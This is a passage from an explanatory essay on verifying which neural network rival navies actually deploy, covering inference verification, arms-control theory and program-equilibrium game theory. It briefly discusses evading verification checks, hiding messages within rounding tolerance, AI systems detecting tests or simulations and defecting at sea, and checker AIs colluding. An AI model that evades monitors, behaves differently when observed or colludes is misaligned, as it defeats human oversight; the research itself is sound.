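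A dishonest host could preload an array to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares two arrays, and the inspector decides at the last moment which to use on the reference and which on the test object. A host who has tailored one array to the fake gets caught half the time. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

In simulations, the 2012 design detected a missing 800 grams of plutonium and a substitution of lead. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later ran an experiment comparing real objects, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

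In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a 2015 review of the method from Sandia National Laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out that a failed test can reveal some or all of the preload, even when the host is honest. If the object is slightly misaligned, its edges show up in the image. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the entire preload and can work out the secret image from it.

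### A match with what?

Even a perfect comparison shows only that two objects are the same. Marleau and colleagues note that all the objects a host presents could match one another and still be equivalent to an empty container. The inspector therefore needs some other reason to believe that the reference object is a warhead.

The original proposal was to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to leave a fake on a weapon it relies on. The reference must be present at every later inspection, so somebody has to guard it with seals and cameras. If the inspectors lose track of it for even a few hours, they can no longer be sure what they are comparing against.

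Weights are easier to handle in this respect. Two files either match or they don't, with no chance variation, and the rival needs to keep only the hash of the reference copy safe. (The practical comparison is harder, because the rival has to be sure that the computer on the boat is really running the file.)

The rival still can't be sure that the reference network is the one the boats use on patrol. A navy could train a restrained network, publish its hash and prove that every boat in the harbour runs it, then load a different one before the boats leave. To guard against this, the rival could pick a boat at random while it is at sea and take the reference from that boat, much as a warhead template can be taken from a deployed missile.

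Even then, the rival would know less than the warhead inspector. If the reference is a warhead, anything that matches it is also a warhead, and everyone knows what a warhead does. But a rival whose reference is a network that controls a real patrol boat still has to test the network to find out when the boat will fire. He can then apply the results to other boats whose weights match.

### Why rivals refuse to be inspected

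Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states keep paying for arms races because inspections that could reveal cheating also reveal too much else. The monitoring state needs enough access to detect a violation, which they call the transparency requirement. The security requirement limits how much access the other state can safely give, because a monitoring state that learns of its weaknesses may prefer to exploit them by attacking or arming.

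A simplified version of their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. In each period, a state that cheats has a chance λ of completing its new weapon. Otherwise, the rival detects the cheating with probability τ. Cheating costs k and brings a gain G if it succeeds. If the weapon is completed or the rival catches the attempt, the deal ends and the state loses its reward for compliance, R. The state complies if

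(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × R ≥ λ × G − k

With invented values of λ = 10%, R = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 4, so the rival needs at least a one-in-three chance of detection.

If spies and satellites already provide a one-in-three chance of catching cheating, Coe and Vaynman expect a deal without inspections. If they provide only a 20% chance, a deal is possible only if the state can safely allow enough access to raise it to a third. If access becomes dangerous once the chance reaches 25%, there will be no deal. Without this danger, their model always allows a deal, however tempting it is to cheat.

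Their historical cases fit this pattern. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, but not aircraft or armies. Limits on those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were. In Iraq, inspectors had to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces to rule out hidden weapons programmes, but what they learned there could also have helped his enemies overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman call such secrets "colocated" with what the inspectors came to check.

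The treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how a better instrument can separate evidence of compliance from secret weapon details. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept these themselves. They settled on intrusive inspections at a single production facility, where a sensor would identify banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones.

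Coe and Vaynman rely largely on what officials said and wrote to infer how dangerous inspections looked to them. Leaders who want a treaty for other reasons may persuade themselves that the risks are small, so the causation could partly run the other way. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics and argues that uncertainty after a change of leadership can make agreements possible.

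### Daley's warning about AI

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the argument to AI, using the example of an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computing and allow it to be monitored. He argues that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Giving monitors more access provides more assurance but exposes more secrets, while restricting access leaves doubts that opponents at home use to demand more. Better AI tools help monitors find violations, but also help them extract secrets from the same data.

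He compares this with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

Daley assumes that both states want early warning of each other's progress, but a state that expects a lasting lead would have little reason to join. His example is about how states train AI rather than how a finished policy behaves, but the difficulty with better tools applies to both.

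### What each disclosure would expose

Weights are an extreme case of colocated secrets. A rival who can use them to compute the boat's next action can also practise against it, as KataGo's opponents did. A navy can't black out the sensitive weights, as it would parts of a document, because the network wouldn't work without them. It also can't take the file back when better tools for reading weights appear. For a combat system, the security requirement would probably rule out disclosing the weights.

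A specification exposes little, but it gives a rival state little assurance unless that state can check it. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had a similar weakness. It limited deployed warheads but did not define what to count, so each side declared whatever number it chose and neither could confirm the other's.

The two sides can adjust how much their test records reveal, and telemetry offers several ways to do it. A navy could disclose a boat's movements and decisions but withhold the raw radar data, much as New START left out the reentry vehicles. It could also limit how many tests it discloses per year and forbid the rival to publish the records. Daley's point about better tools is a reason to keep the number low. A rival with a log of a million encounters could train its own network to imitate the boat and practise against the imitation, but an imitation trained on a few hundred encounters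 would probably be poor.

An identity proof is the closest of these to the missile sensor, since it can show a match without revealing the weights. But Coe and Vaynman expect that the faster a state can cheat, the more closely it must be monitored. A battleship took years to build, whereas a navy can replace a boat's weights in minutes. The rival would therefore have to repeat the check often, perhaps throughout a patrol. Even if the weights stayed secret, frequent checks would reveal when the navy had updated its boats.

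## Proving that the disclosed weights are the ones running

A navy can show its rival one network and install another. An identity proof should rule this out by linking the reference copy, which somebody has inspected or tested, to the computation that chooses the boat's actions. Matching hashes aren't enough, because the boat's computer may load some other file. (The rival also needs a reason to trust the reference copy itself, as with a warhead template.)

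Most of the experiments use language models, because customers who pay a company to run a published model have a similar problem. They see only the answers, and the company could save money by running a cheaper version.

### Three ways to link a file to its outputs

A computer can take the hash inside protected hardware as it loads the weights. A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that runs only approved programs and hides their data even from the chip's owner. It computes a hash of the weights and code and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. The rival checks the signature and compares the hash with the one from the tests. The weights stay secret, but an owner who extracts the key can sign any hash. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that Nvidia didn't design its version to withstand advanced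 physical attacks. A navy could carry out such an attack in its own dockyard, with no time limit.

The disclosing state can instead keep a log of the network's inputs and outputs. The rival picks entries at random, runs the reference copy on the same inputs and compares the outputs. This requires the weights, or a computer that both sides trust to hold them. The rival also has to know that the log is genuine, since a navy could produce one in harbour with the reference copy while a different network steers the boat. To check this, the rival could compare some entries with observations from its own ships.

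A cryptographic proof of the computation requires neither protected hardware nor giving the rival access to the weights. The discloser publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash, and attaches a proof to each output. The rival can check from the proof that the committed weights turn this input into this output, and he learns nothing else about them. Such proofs are slow to generate for large models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. If the time fell in proportion to the number of weights, a proof for one of the 11,000-weight collision-avoidance networks would take a few thousandths of a second. Fixed overhead would add to that, but such proofs may be practical for a small network long before they are practical for a language model.

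Scher and Thiergart's report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and includes feasibility estimates:

| Method | Feasibility | Time to design and build |
|---|---|---|
| Hash in protected hardware | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Re-running a sample (rated for training runs) | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust with the weights | Medium | 1–6 years |

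"Medium" means that a method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve within a year. The estimates assume a political effort comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. They made the estimates in November 2024, mainly with data centres in mind, where inspectors can visit and install cameras. A patrol boat's computer is much simpler, but inspectors cannot watch it while the boat is operating.

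### Why the same weights can give different answers

Re-running a sample is complicated because the same weights and input don't always produce the same output. The outputs can differ because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer rounds to three significant digits after every addition, and a = 100, b = 0.4 and c = 0.4.

(a + b) + c: 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and 100 + 0.4 again rounds to 100

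a + (b + c): 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101

The graphics chips (GPUs) that run most large networks split a long sum into parts, add up the parts in parallel and combine the results. How they split it depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). A user's answer can therefore change because other people are using the same server.

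Such a difference rarely matters unless two options are nearly tied. Suppose the patrol boat's network gives "wait" a score of 101, and the score for "fire a flare" is the sum of 100 and four terms of 0.4. If the computer adds the small terms to 100 one at a time, each is lost in rounding, so the flare scores 100 and the boat waits. If it adds the small terms together first, the flare scores 101.6, which rounds to 102, and the boat fires.

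Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found the same thing in a language model. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model always chose the more probable word, so the two answers differed at this point. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so the answers may continue to differ.

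### How much the outputs vary

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems. They ran each model in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated the tests in three number formats. Bfloat16, a common format for language models, stores 7 binary digits of a number's fraction, while float16 stores 10 and float32 stores 23.

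In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) isolated the effect of batch size in three other experiments, one for each of three models, by changing nothing else. The table shows Khatri's results alongside those for the least stable model in the study by Yuan and colleagues:

| Number format | Variation in test score across 12 setups (standard deviation) | Prompts with different words at some point by the 20th token, after a change of batch size |
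|---|---|---|
| Bfloat16 | 9.15 points | 25% |
| Float16 | 5.74 points | 3.6% |
| Float32 | 0 | 0% |

The test scores come from a competition with only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is less than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's score varied by only about one point in bfloat16. But the answers varied much more. In bfloat16, more than 90% of them differed at some point from one setup to another, compared with 2.2% in float32. A rival can tolerate this variation when estimating how often a system succeeds, but not when predicting a particular decision.

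The hardware had smaller effects. The probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on Nvidia's A100 than on its L40S. Float32 reduces all of these effects, but Yuan and colleagues say it doubles the memory and time required. A navy could easily accept that for a network with a few thousand weights.

Rounding is less of a problem for someone who looks inside the network. Khatri also tested probes of the kind researchers use to detect deceptive answers. Only 0.076% of the probes' classifications differed between two runs that read the same prompt. On generated text, the classifications differed in 12.9% of cases where the words had diverged, but in at most 0.15% where they had not.

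### Five companies, one model

Companies also make different choices about how to run the same published model. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five companies offering Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights Meta has released, and measured how far each company's answers departed from what the researchers' own copy would have produced.

Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit original. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what the company advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template with older standing instructions, the text that a language model receives before the user's first message. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference, and they caution that a large difference doesn't mean the answers are worse.

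Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, compared other companies' versions of the model with its own. Some were only 61–72% similar to Moonshot's in how they used tools, such as a search engine. A customer who had verified the hash of the published weights would have expected a closer match.

### Checking outputs within a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", to tell harmless rounding from a real change. The random numbers that help a language model pick its words come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. In a common method, the computer calculates for each possible word

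total = score + temperature × random number

and picks the word with the highest total. The temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. A verifier who knows the seed can generate the same random numbers, so he should nearly always get the same word. In the experiments, over 98% of words matched.

When the logged word differs from the verifier's choice, DiFR measures how much lower its total is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verifier calculates totals of 2.4 for "wait" and 2.3 for "flare", but the logged word is "flare". Rounding might explain a gap of only 0.1. If the totals were 3.9 and 1.5, the gap would be 2.4, and a different network or setting would be a more likely explanation. DiFR averages the gaps over many words and flags a problem if the average is higher than in honest runs.

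The hardest model to check was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights. The honest runs for comparison came from two types of GPU. The figures below are the probability that a set of faulty outputs gets a higher average than a set of honest ones, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Change | 300 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 |
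| Stored intermediate results rounded to 8 bits | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.769 |

A hash of the weights would miss the changes to the seed, the intermediate results and the temperature, because none of them alters the weights. It could even miss the rounding to 4 bits if the program rounded the weights after loading the correct file.

Even a change of temperature that falls within the tolerance can alter how a policy behaves. A boat that fires a flare with a probability of 12% at a temperature of 1.0 would fire with a probability of 14% at 1.1. The standard DiFR check also missed a planted bug that picked one word in a hundred at random, with equal probability, from the two most probable words. Other ways of combining the same gaps detected the bug, and a simpler measure, based on how improbable the chosen words are, detected the change of temperature.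 The standard check detected both when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

An operator can also exploit the tolerance. Whenever two options are nearly tied, he can choose the one he prefers and blame rounding, and he could use such choices to send hidden messages. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checks of this kind on a 30-billion-weight model can cut the capacity for hidden messages to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, but not to zero. Because DiFR averages over many outputs, a boat that departs from its policy once in a million decisions would hardly affect the result.

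### Re-running to the last digit

If the verifier could reproduce every rounding error, he wouldn't need a tolerance. Engineers had already achieved this on fixed hardware by forcing the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but an early version of that method reduced the speed by about 20%. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, takes a different approach, which is to leave the software alone and record enough to repeat its rounding. The verifier needs to know:

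- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format in use
- how the operator divided the model among several GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

The batch size is the only setting that changes while the system runs, so the operator has to log one extra integer per step. With the batch size and the other settings fixed, repeated runs of standard software gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were some models that store their weights as integers, because their software added numbers in whatever order the chip's processing units finished, and nobody can reconstruct that order afterwards.

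Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, so a verifier can check the work without owning the same chips. For one type of block in a 4-billion-weight model, the program exactly reproduced the results of the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the more complicated attention block, which combines information from different words, it matched all 71 million numbers compared.

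The imitation is slow, so the verifier checks a sample. If a share p of the log is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one entry in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry. Cankaya estimates that running this many checks a day on a large language model would take about three high-end processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many once the overhead of imitating a GPU is included. A state could afford that. But if only one entry in a million is false, the same number of checks has a 0.3% chance of finding one. A rival would do better to choose some of the entries itself, starting with any encounter in which the boat fired.

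Cankaya tested the method only on Nvidia's chips, and the imitation doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word and include most of the leading models. On newer GPUs, short inputs can trigger code that Nvidia keeps secret. The operator also has to reveal its chips and software, which a navy may consider secret. On the other hand, a boat's computer handles one stream of sensor data on fixed hardware, so its batch size would probably never change. Exact re-running would also have dealt with the problem in Lockheed Martin's simulated dogfights, where tiny differences between GPUs sometimes reversed the result.

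### What a hash of the weights leaves out

Suppose a rival has verified that the weights in service match the reference copy, and the disclosing state then offers to prove, part by part, that the rest of the running system matches too. Some parts matter mainly for a patrol boat and others for a language model that advises its commander.

| Part added to the proof | What could have differed without it | What the rival can conclude once it matches |
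|---|---|---|
| Code, including settings and guards | The boat ignores the network's output near a port, or runs at a higher temperature | The system uses the network in the same way as in the tests |
| Number format, with the chip and batch size | Rounding reverses a near tie | The same network input gives exactly the same scores |
| Standing instructions | The adviser's instructions tell it to favour a first strike | The adviser starts every conversation from the same text |
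| Input processing | New radar software reports distances in miles instead of kilometres | The same raw sensor readings or messages give the same network input |
| Random seed | One boat fires and another waits, although both had a 12% chance of firing | The same sequence of inputs gives the same choices, not just the same odds |
| Tools | The adviser's database lists a fishing vessel as a warship | The system can look up the same information and trigger the same actions |

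A mistake in the code can do serious damage even when the weights are correct. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that prevented its models from choosing the most probable words. For weeks, some users who wrote in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, even though every hash of the weights would have matched.

For a patrol boat, the input processing probably matters most after the code. The network in the first example fired at ships that were close and fast. If an engineer changes the unit of distance from kilometres to miles without changing the weights, a ship 4 km away appears as 2.5, so the network treats it as much closer than it is. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the network's score rises from −2 to 1 and the boat fires a flare.

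A state might not want to prove all of this. The seed is especially sensitive because a rival who knows it can predict each random choice, not just the odds. A navy could commit to the seed by publishing its hash before the patrol, and reveal the seed only afterwards. The rival could then check the boat's choices without having been able to predict them.

### What carries over from the reference copy

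If the reference copy has some property, an identity proof can show that the deployed system has it too, by establishing that the two are identical in every respect that affects that property. The proof doesn't show that the reference copy has the property, so that needs separate evidence.

Suppose two rival navies together run one navy's complete patrol-boat system through 3,000 independent encounters, and it never fires on a harmless ship. By the rule of three, the owner's rival can be 95% confident that the system fires on harmless ships in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters of that kind. If the owner then proves that 40 other boats run the same system, the bound applies to all 40 in similar encounters. The bound doesn't get tighter, because more copies of a policy provide no more evidence about it. The boats also share any flaws, so a captain who has learned to trick one can trick the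 others the same way.

A simple formula shows when the proof is worth having. Let m be the rival's confidence that the deployed system matches the reference copy, r his confidence that the reference copy is safe, and b his confidence that an unknown system from the same navy is safe. His confidence in the deployed system is then

m × r + (1 − m) × b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 50% and that the rival initially thinks a match is 60% likely. An identity proof raises m to 100%:

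| What the rival knows about the reference copy | Confidence before the proof | Confidence after the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Tests went well (r = 99%) | 79% | 99% |
| Nobody has tested it (r = 50%) | 50% | 50% |
| Tests revealed a serious fault (r = 10%) | 26% | 10% |

The proof is most valuable to a navy whose system has passed demanding tests. If the system is untested, the proof doesn't change how safe the rival thinks the boat is, although knowing that the weights match may still matter to programs that base their choices on whether they face an exact copy. A navy whose system did badly in tests would be better off if the rival still suspected that the boat was running something else.

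## Programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves

Game theorists have described programs for which a match alone settles how the other side will act. They usually study them with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For two navies in a strait, cooperating could mean keeping their boats' guns unloaded, and defecting could mean getting ready to shoot first. With one common set of payoffs, a navy gets:

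| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Navy cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Navy defects | 4 | 1 |

Each navy scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its rival does. Standard game theory therefore predicts that both will defect and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

### A program that compares files

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game by having each player submit a program that makes the choice. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text. The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who explained that a program is a set of instructions but also a file that programs can read and compare. Tennenholtz's program needs little more than one line:

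if the other program's text is identical to this program's text, cooperate; otherwise, defect

If both navies submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each navy gets 3. If one navy submits a different program, the texts differ, the other navy's program defects, and the navy that switched gets at most 1. Neither navy can gain by switching alone, so the two matching programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

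The comparison requires no understanding of the other program. A navy needs to know only that its own program cooperates with exact copies and defects against everything else, because a program with identical text must do the same. The program could contain a million weights that nobody can interpret, as long as they did not affect this choice.

Programs of this kind can also stabilise many other outcomes, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst, which in this game is 1. For example, the first navy's boats could always cooperate and the second navy's only half the time. The first navy would get 1.5 on average and the second 3.5, and neither could do better by switching programs. Mutual defection also remains stable, since nothing does better than defecting against a program that always defects. The theory shows that cooperation can last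 once both navies have submitted the right program, but it doesn't explain how they would come to choose it.

### The same text on both sides

This equilibrium is very fragile, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If programmers in two communities write slightly different versions of the program, the versions defect against each other, even though both programmers wanted cooperation. Rival navies are unlikely to have identical software, because their boats have different engines, radars and weapons, and a network trained for one would probably steer the other badly.

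An identity proof for deployed weights compares a navy's boat with that navy's own reference copy, not with the other navy's boat. Even a match between the two navies' boats would not be enough for cooperation, because the policy also has to act on the match. Two boats running the same network that always shoots first would match and still shoot at each other. The patrol boat's network in the first example has inputs for speed and distance but none for the other boat's software, so its choice can't depend on a match.

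Two navies using Tennenholtz's scheme would still need an identity proof. In his game, one computer runs both programs, so each program reads the text that is in use. The navies have no such computer, so each would have to prove that the text it shows is the one its boats run, including the guards and settings that comparing the weights would not check.

### Programs that look for a proof

A program can be less strict if it examines what the other program will do instead of comparing texts. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that do this with mathematical proofs. These programs can cooperate with programs whose text differs from theirs, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

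Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied versions with a limit on the length of the proof. Their main example is DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs of up to *k* characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A defector can't exploit DUPOC, because there is no valid proof that a defector will cooperate.

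Two copies of DUPOC seem to be stuck, since each will cooperate only after proving that the other will. Critch and colleagues put the question to a total of about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect. In fact, both cooperate if *k* is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about statements that are true if they are provable. The argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself:

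S: If S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. Proofs can be checked step by step, so there is also a proof that S has a proof. Together with S, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Both programs find that proof, so they cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what S states, so these steps are a proof of S.
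5. S therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

CUPOD looks more generous, since it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. But by the same reasoning, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other and get only 1 each, because here the prediction that comes true is that both defect.

Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to consider first adopting rules more like DUPOC's. Two navies that hold back mainly because neither can predict the other might stop doing so once each has read the other's plans.

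When DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this by a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC turns it into CUPOD. In their proof system, the same swap turns every proof into another proof of equal length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

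DUPOC's main weakness is that it cooperates only with programs it can analyse. If a program would cooperate but is too complex for a short proof, DUPOC defects against it. Cooper and colleagues think that proofs about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible, and even for the small ACAS Xu networks, solvers could prove only narrow statements. The search is also slow if DUPOC tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, because the time required grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try promising proofs first. Two navies that expected to need the argument above could have their programs start with it.

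### Programs that run each other

A navy that has the rival's weights and code can run the rival's policy without understanding it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that relies on this:

with a small probability ε, cooperate; otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its choice

Without the first part, two such programs would never finish, because the first would run the second to see what it does, the second would run the first, and so on. If ε is 5%, each program in this chain has a 5% chance of cooperating without running anything, which ends the chain. The chain contains 20 programs on average and more than 100 in only 0.6% of cases. The last program cooperates, the one that ran it copies that choice, and so does every program before it.

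A program that always defects gets a payoff of 4 in the 5% of cases in which Oesterheld's program cooperates without checking its opponent, and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.15. Cooperating would get it 3. Oesterheld likens his program to tit-for-tat.

The two navies' programs no longer need to have the same text. They would still cooperate if one used an ε of 5% and the other 3%. Cooper and colleagues add that this approach works against programs that are hard to interpret, since it only requires running them.

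With three players, however, the simple version may never stop. If each program has a 95% chance of running each of the two others, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and their number can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The number of simulation levels is how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.05 and the list starts with 0.62, 0.31 and 0.03, there are two levels. Each simulated program gets the list with at least one number removed from the front, which puts it on a lower level. At level zero, a program chooses without running anything. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's can.

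Kovarik (2024) analyses agents that, before they act, watch a joint simulation of their situation, which itself contains further simulations. This is strategically equivalent to repeating the original game infinitely many times, so the agents can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate.

Simulating a rival's policy is useful to a navy only if the policy can't detect the simulation. Otherwise, it could cooperate in the simulation and defect at sea. The programs that Cooper and colleagues designed can't detect when they are being simulated because a simulated program has no information about how many levels are above it. A boat's network might well detect the difference between real and simulated radar, just as some systems can detect that they are being tested.

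The rival's policy also has to respond to the navy's own program. If the rival's boat cooperates regardless of the software it meets, the navy can find this out by running the network, but it then does better by defecting, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that neural networks are badly suited to responding to each other's weights, because feeding one large network's weights into another takes too much computation and many different sets of weights can represent the same behaviour. They instead had language models write the policies as readable code and revise each one after reading the opponent's. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a game about gathering food on a grid, none of which is much like a naval encounter.

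### Disclosing only to a program that reciprocates

A navy that hands over its weights for simulation also lets the rival look for weaknesses. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) examines a similar problem, in which two countries are on the verge of war over territory. The first country proposes how to divide it without knowing whether the second country's army is strong or weak. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, it offers too little to satisfy a strong opponent, and a strong opponent goes to war.

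Inspectors could establish the second country's strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. While the first country has to guess, a sneak attack isn't worth the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that attacking the right place gains 2 and attacking the wrong one loses 3. A guess then loses 0.5 on average, but an attack after the inspection gains 2 for certain. If the second country is strong, it may therefore prefer war to an inspection.

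DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure depend on the other side's program. Each country's program reveals that country's secrets only to a program committed to the agreed outcome, which here would rule out the sneak attack. A country that submits any other program learns nothing and faces punishment. Both programs could wait forever for the other to qualify, so the practical version extends Oesterheld's method to prevent this. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems lack the transparency and binding commitment the scheme requires.

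### Partial transparency

The programs described so far can read each other in full. Duclaux and colleagues consider cases with less information, for example when one side can only send queries to the other's model, or knows only which company made it. In their model of partial transparency, both players choose from a known list of programs. Each program then receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program on the list. This belief can depend on which program the other player chose. Under full transparency, it assigns 100% to the right program, and under no transparency, it is the same whatever the other player chose.

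A program cooperates if the belief assigns enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with. Duclaux and colleagues call the required probability the program's caution. Suppose the belief assigns 50% to DUPOC, 20% to a program that always cooperates and 30% to one that always defects. DUPOC would cooperate with the first two, which have a combined probability of 70%. A version of DUPOC with a caution of 60% therefore cooperates, while one with a caution of 80% defects.

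The experiments used eight simple programs and slightly different payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1). The team measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. At each level of transparency, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common.

More transparency generally led to more cooperation, with a sudden jump. When caution was 0.8 and beliefs reflected how similarly programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. When caution was 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. When caution was 1, programs cooperated only if they were certain, which required full transparency.

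These thresholds apply to eight toy programs and can't be transferred to navies. They also depend on an assumption about some proofs whose minimum length nobody knows. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. The cooperation worries Duclaux and colleagues because AI systems that are supposed to check each other might collude instead.

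Duclaux and colleagues also prove a more general theorem. If each side can make its program do anything without changing what the other side observes, then the only stable outcomes under partial transparency are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. They give tests as an example, because a player can change what its program does outside the tested situations without the other side noticing.

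### How sure a navy has to be

The original payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 show how much confidence a navy needs before it cooperates. Suppose the rival's boat is either a conditional cooperator, which cooperates only if it can establish that the navy's boat will too, or a defector. If *q* is the probability that it is a conditional cooperator, then

cooperating pays 3 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

defecting pays 1 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1

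The navy should cooperate if *q* is above 1/3.

The second line assumes that the conditional cooperator detects the navy's defection and defects as well. If the navy could defect undetected, defecting would yield 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q, which is always one point more than cooperating. Cooperation therefore requires both that the navy trust the rival's policy and that the rival be able to judge the navy's.

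Suppose the navy starts with a *q* of 0.2. Cooperating would pay only 0.6, so it defects. The rival then publishes a clean test record, which a conditional cooperator always produces. If a defector produces one a quarter of the time, the navy's new estimate is

q = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5

The expected value of cooperating is now 1.5. But if defectors always behave well in tests, the estimate stays at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2, so the navy has learned nothing. With a starting estimate of 0.2, a clean record justifies cooperation only if defectors produce one less than half the time.

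The figure of a quarter assumes that defectors submit the network they deploy. Suppose that without an identity proof, 60% of them would submit a harmless substitute, which always passes, and 40% would submit the real network. The probability that a defector produces a clean record is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7.

| What the navy has seen | Chance that a defector could show this | q | Cooperating pays |
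|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Clean record without an identity proof | 70% | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Clean record with an identity proof | 25% | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Clean record with an identity proof, if defectors always pass tests | 100% | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Identity proof without a test record | 100% | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Proof that the rival runs the navy's own program, which cooperates only with exact copies | 0% | 1.00 | 3.0 |

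In this example, the identity proof makes the difference between defecting and cooperating, but only because the tests were informative.

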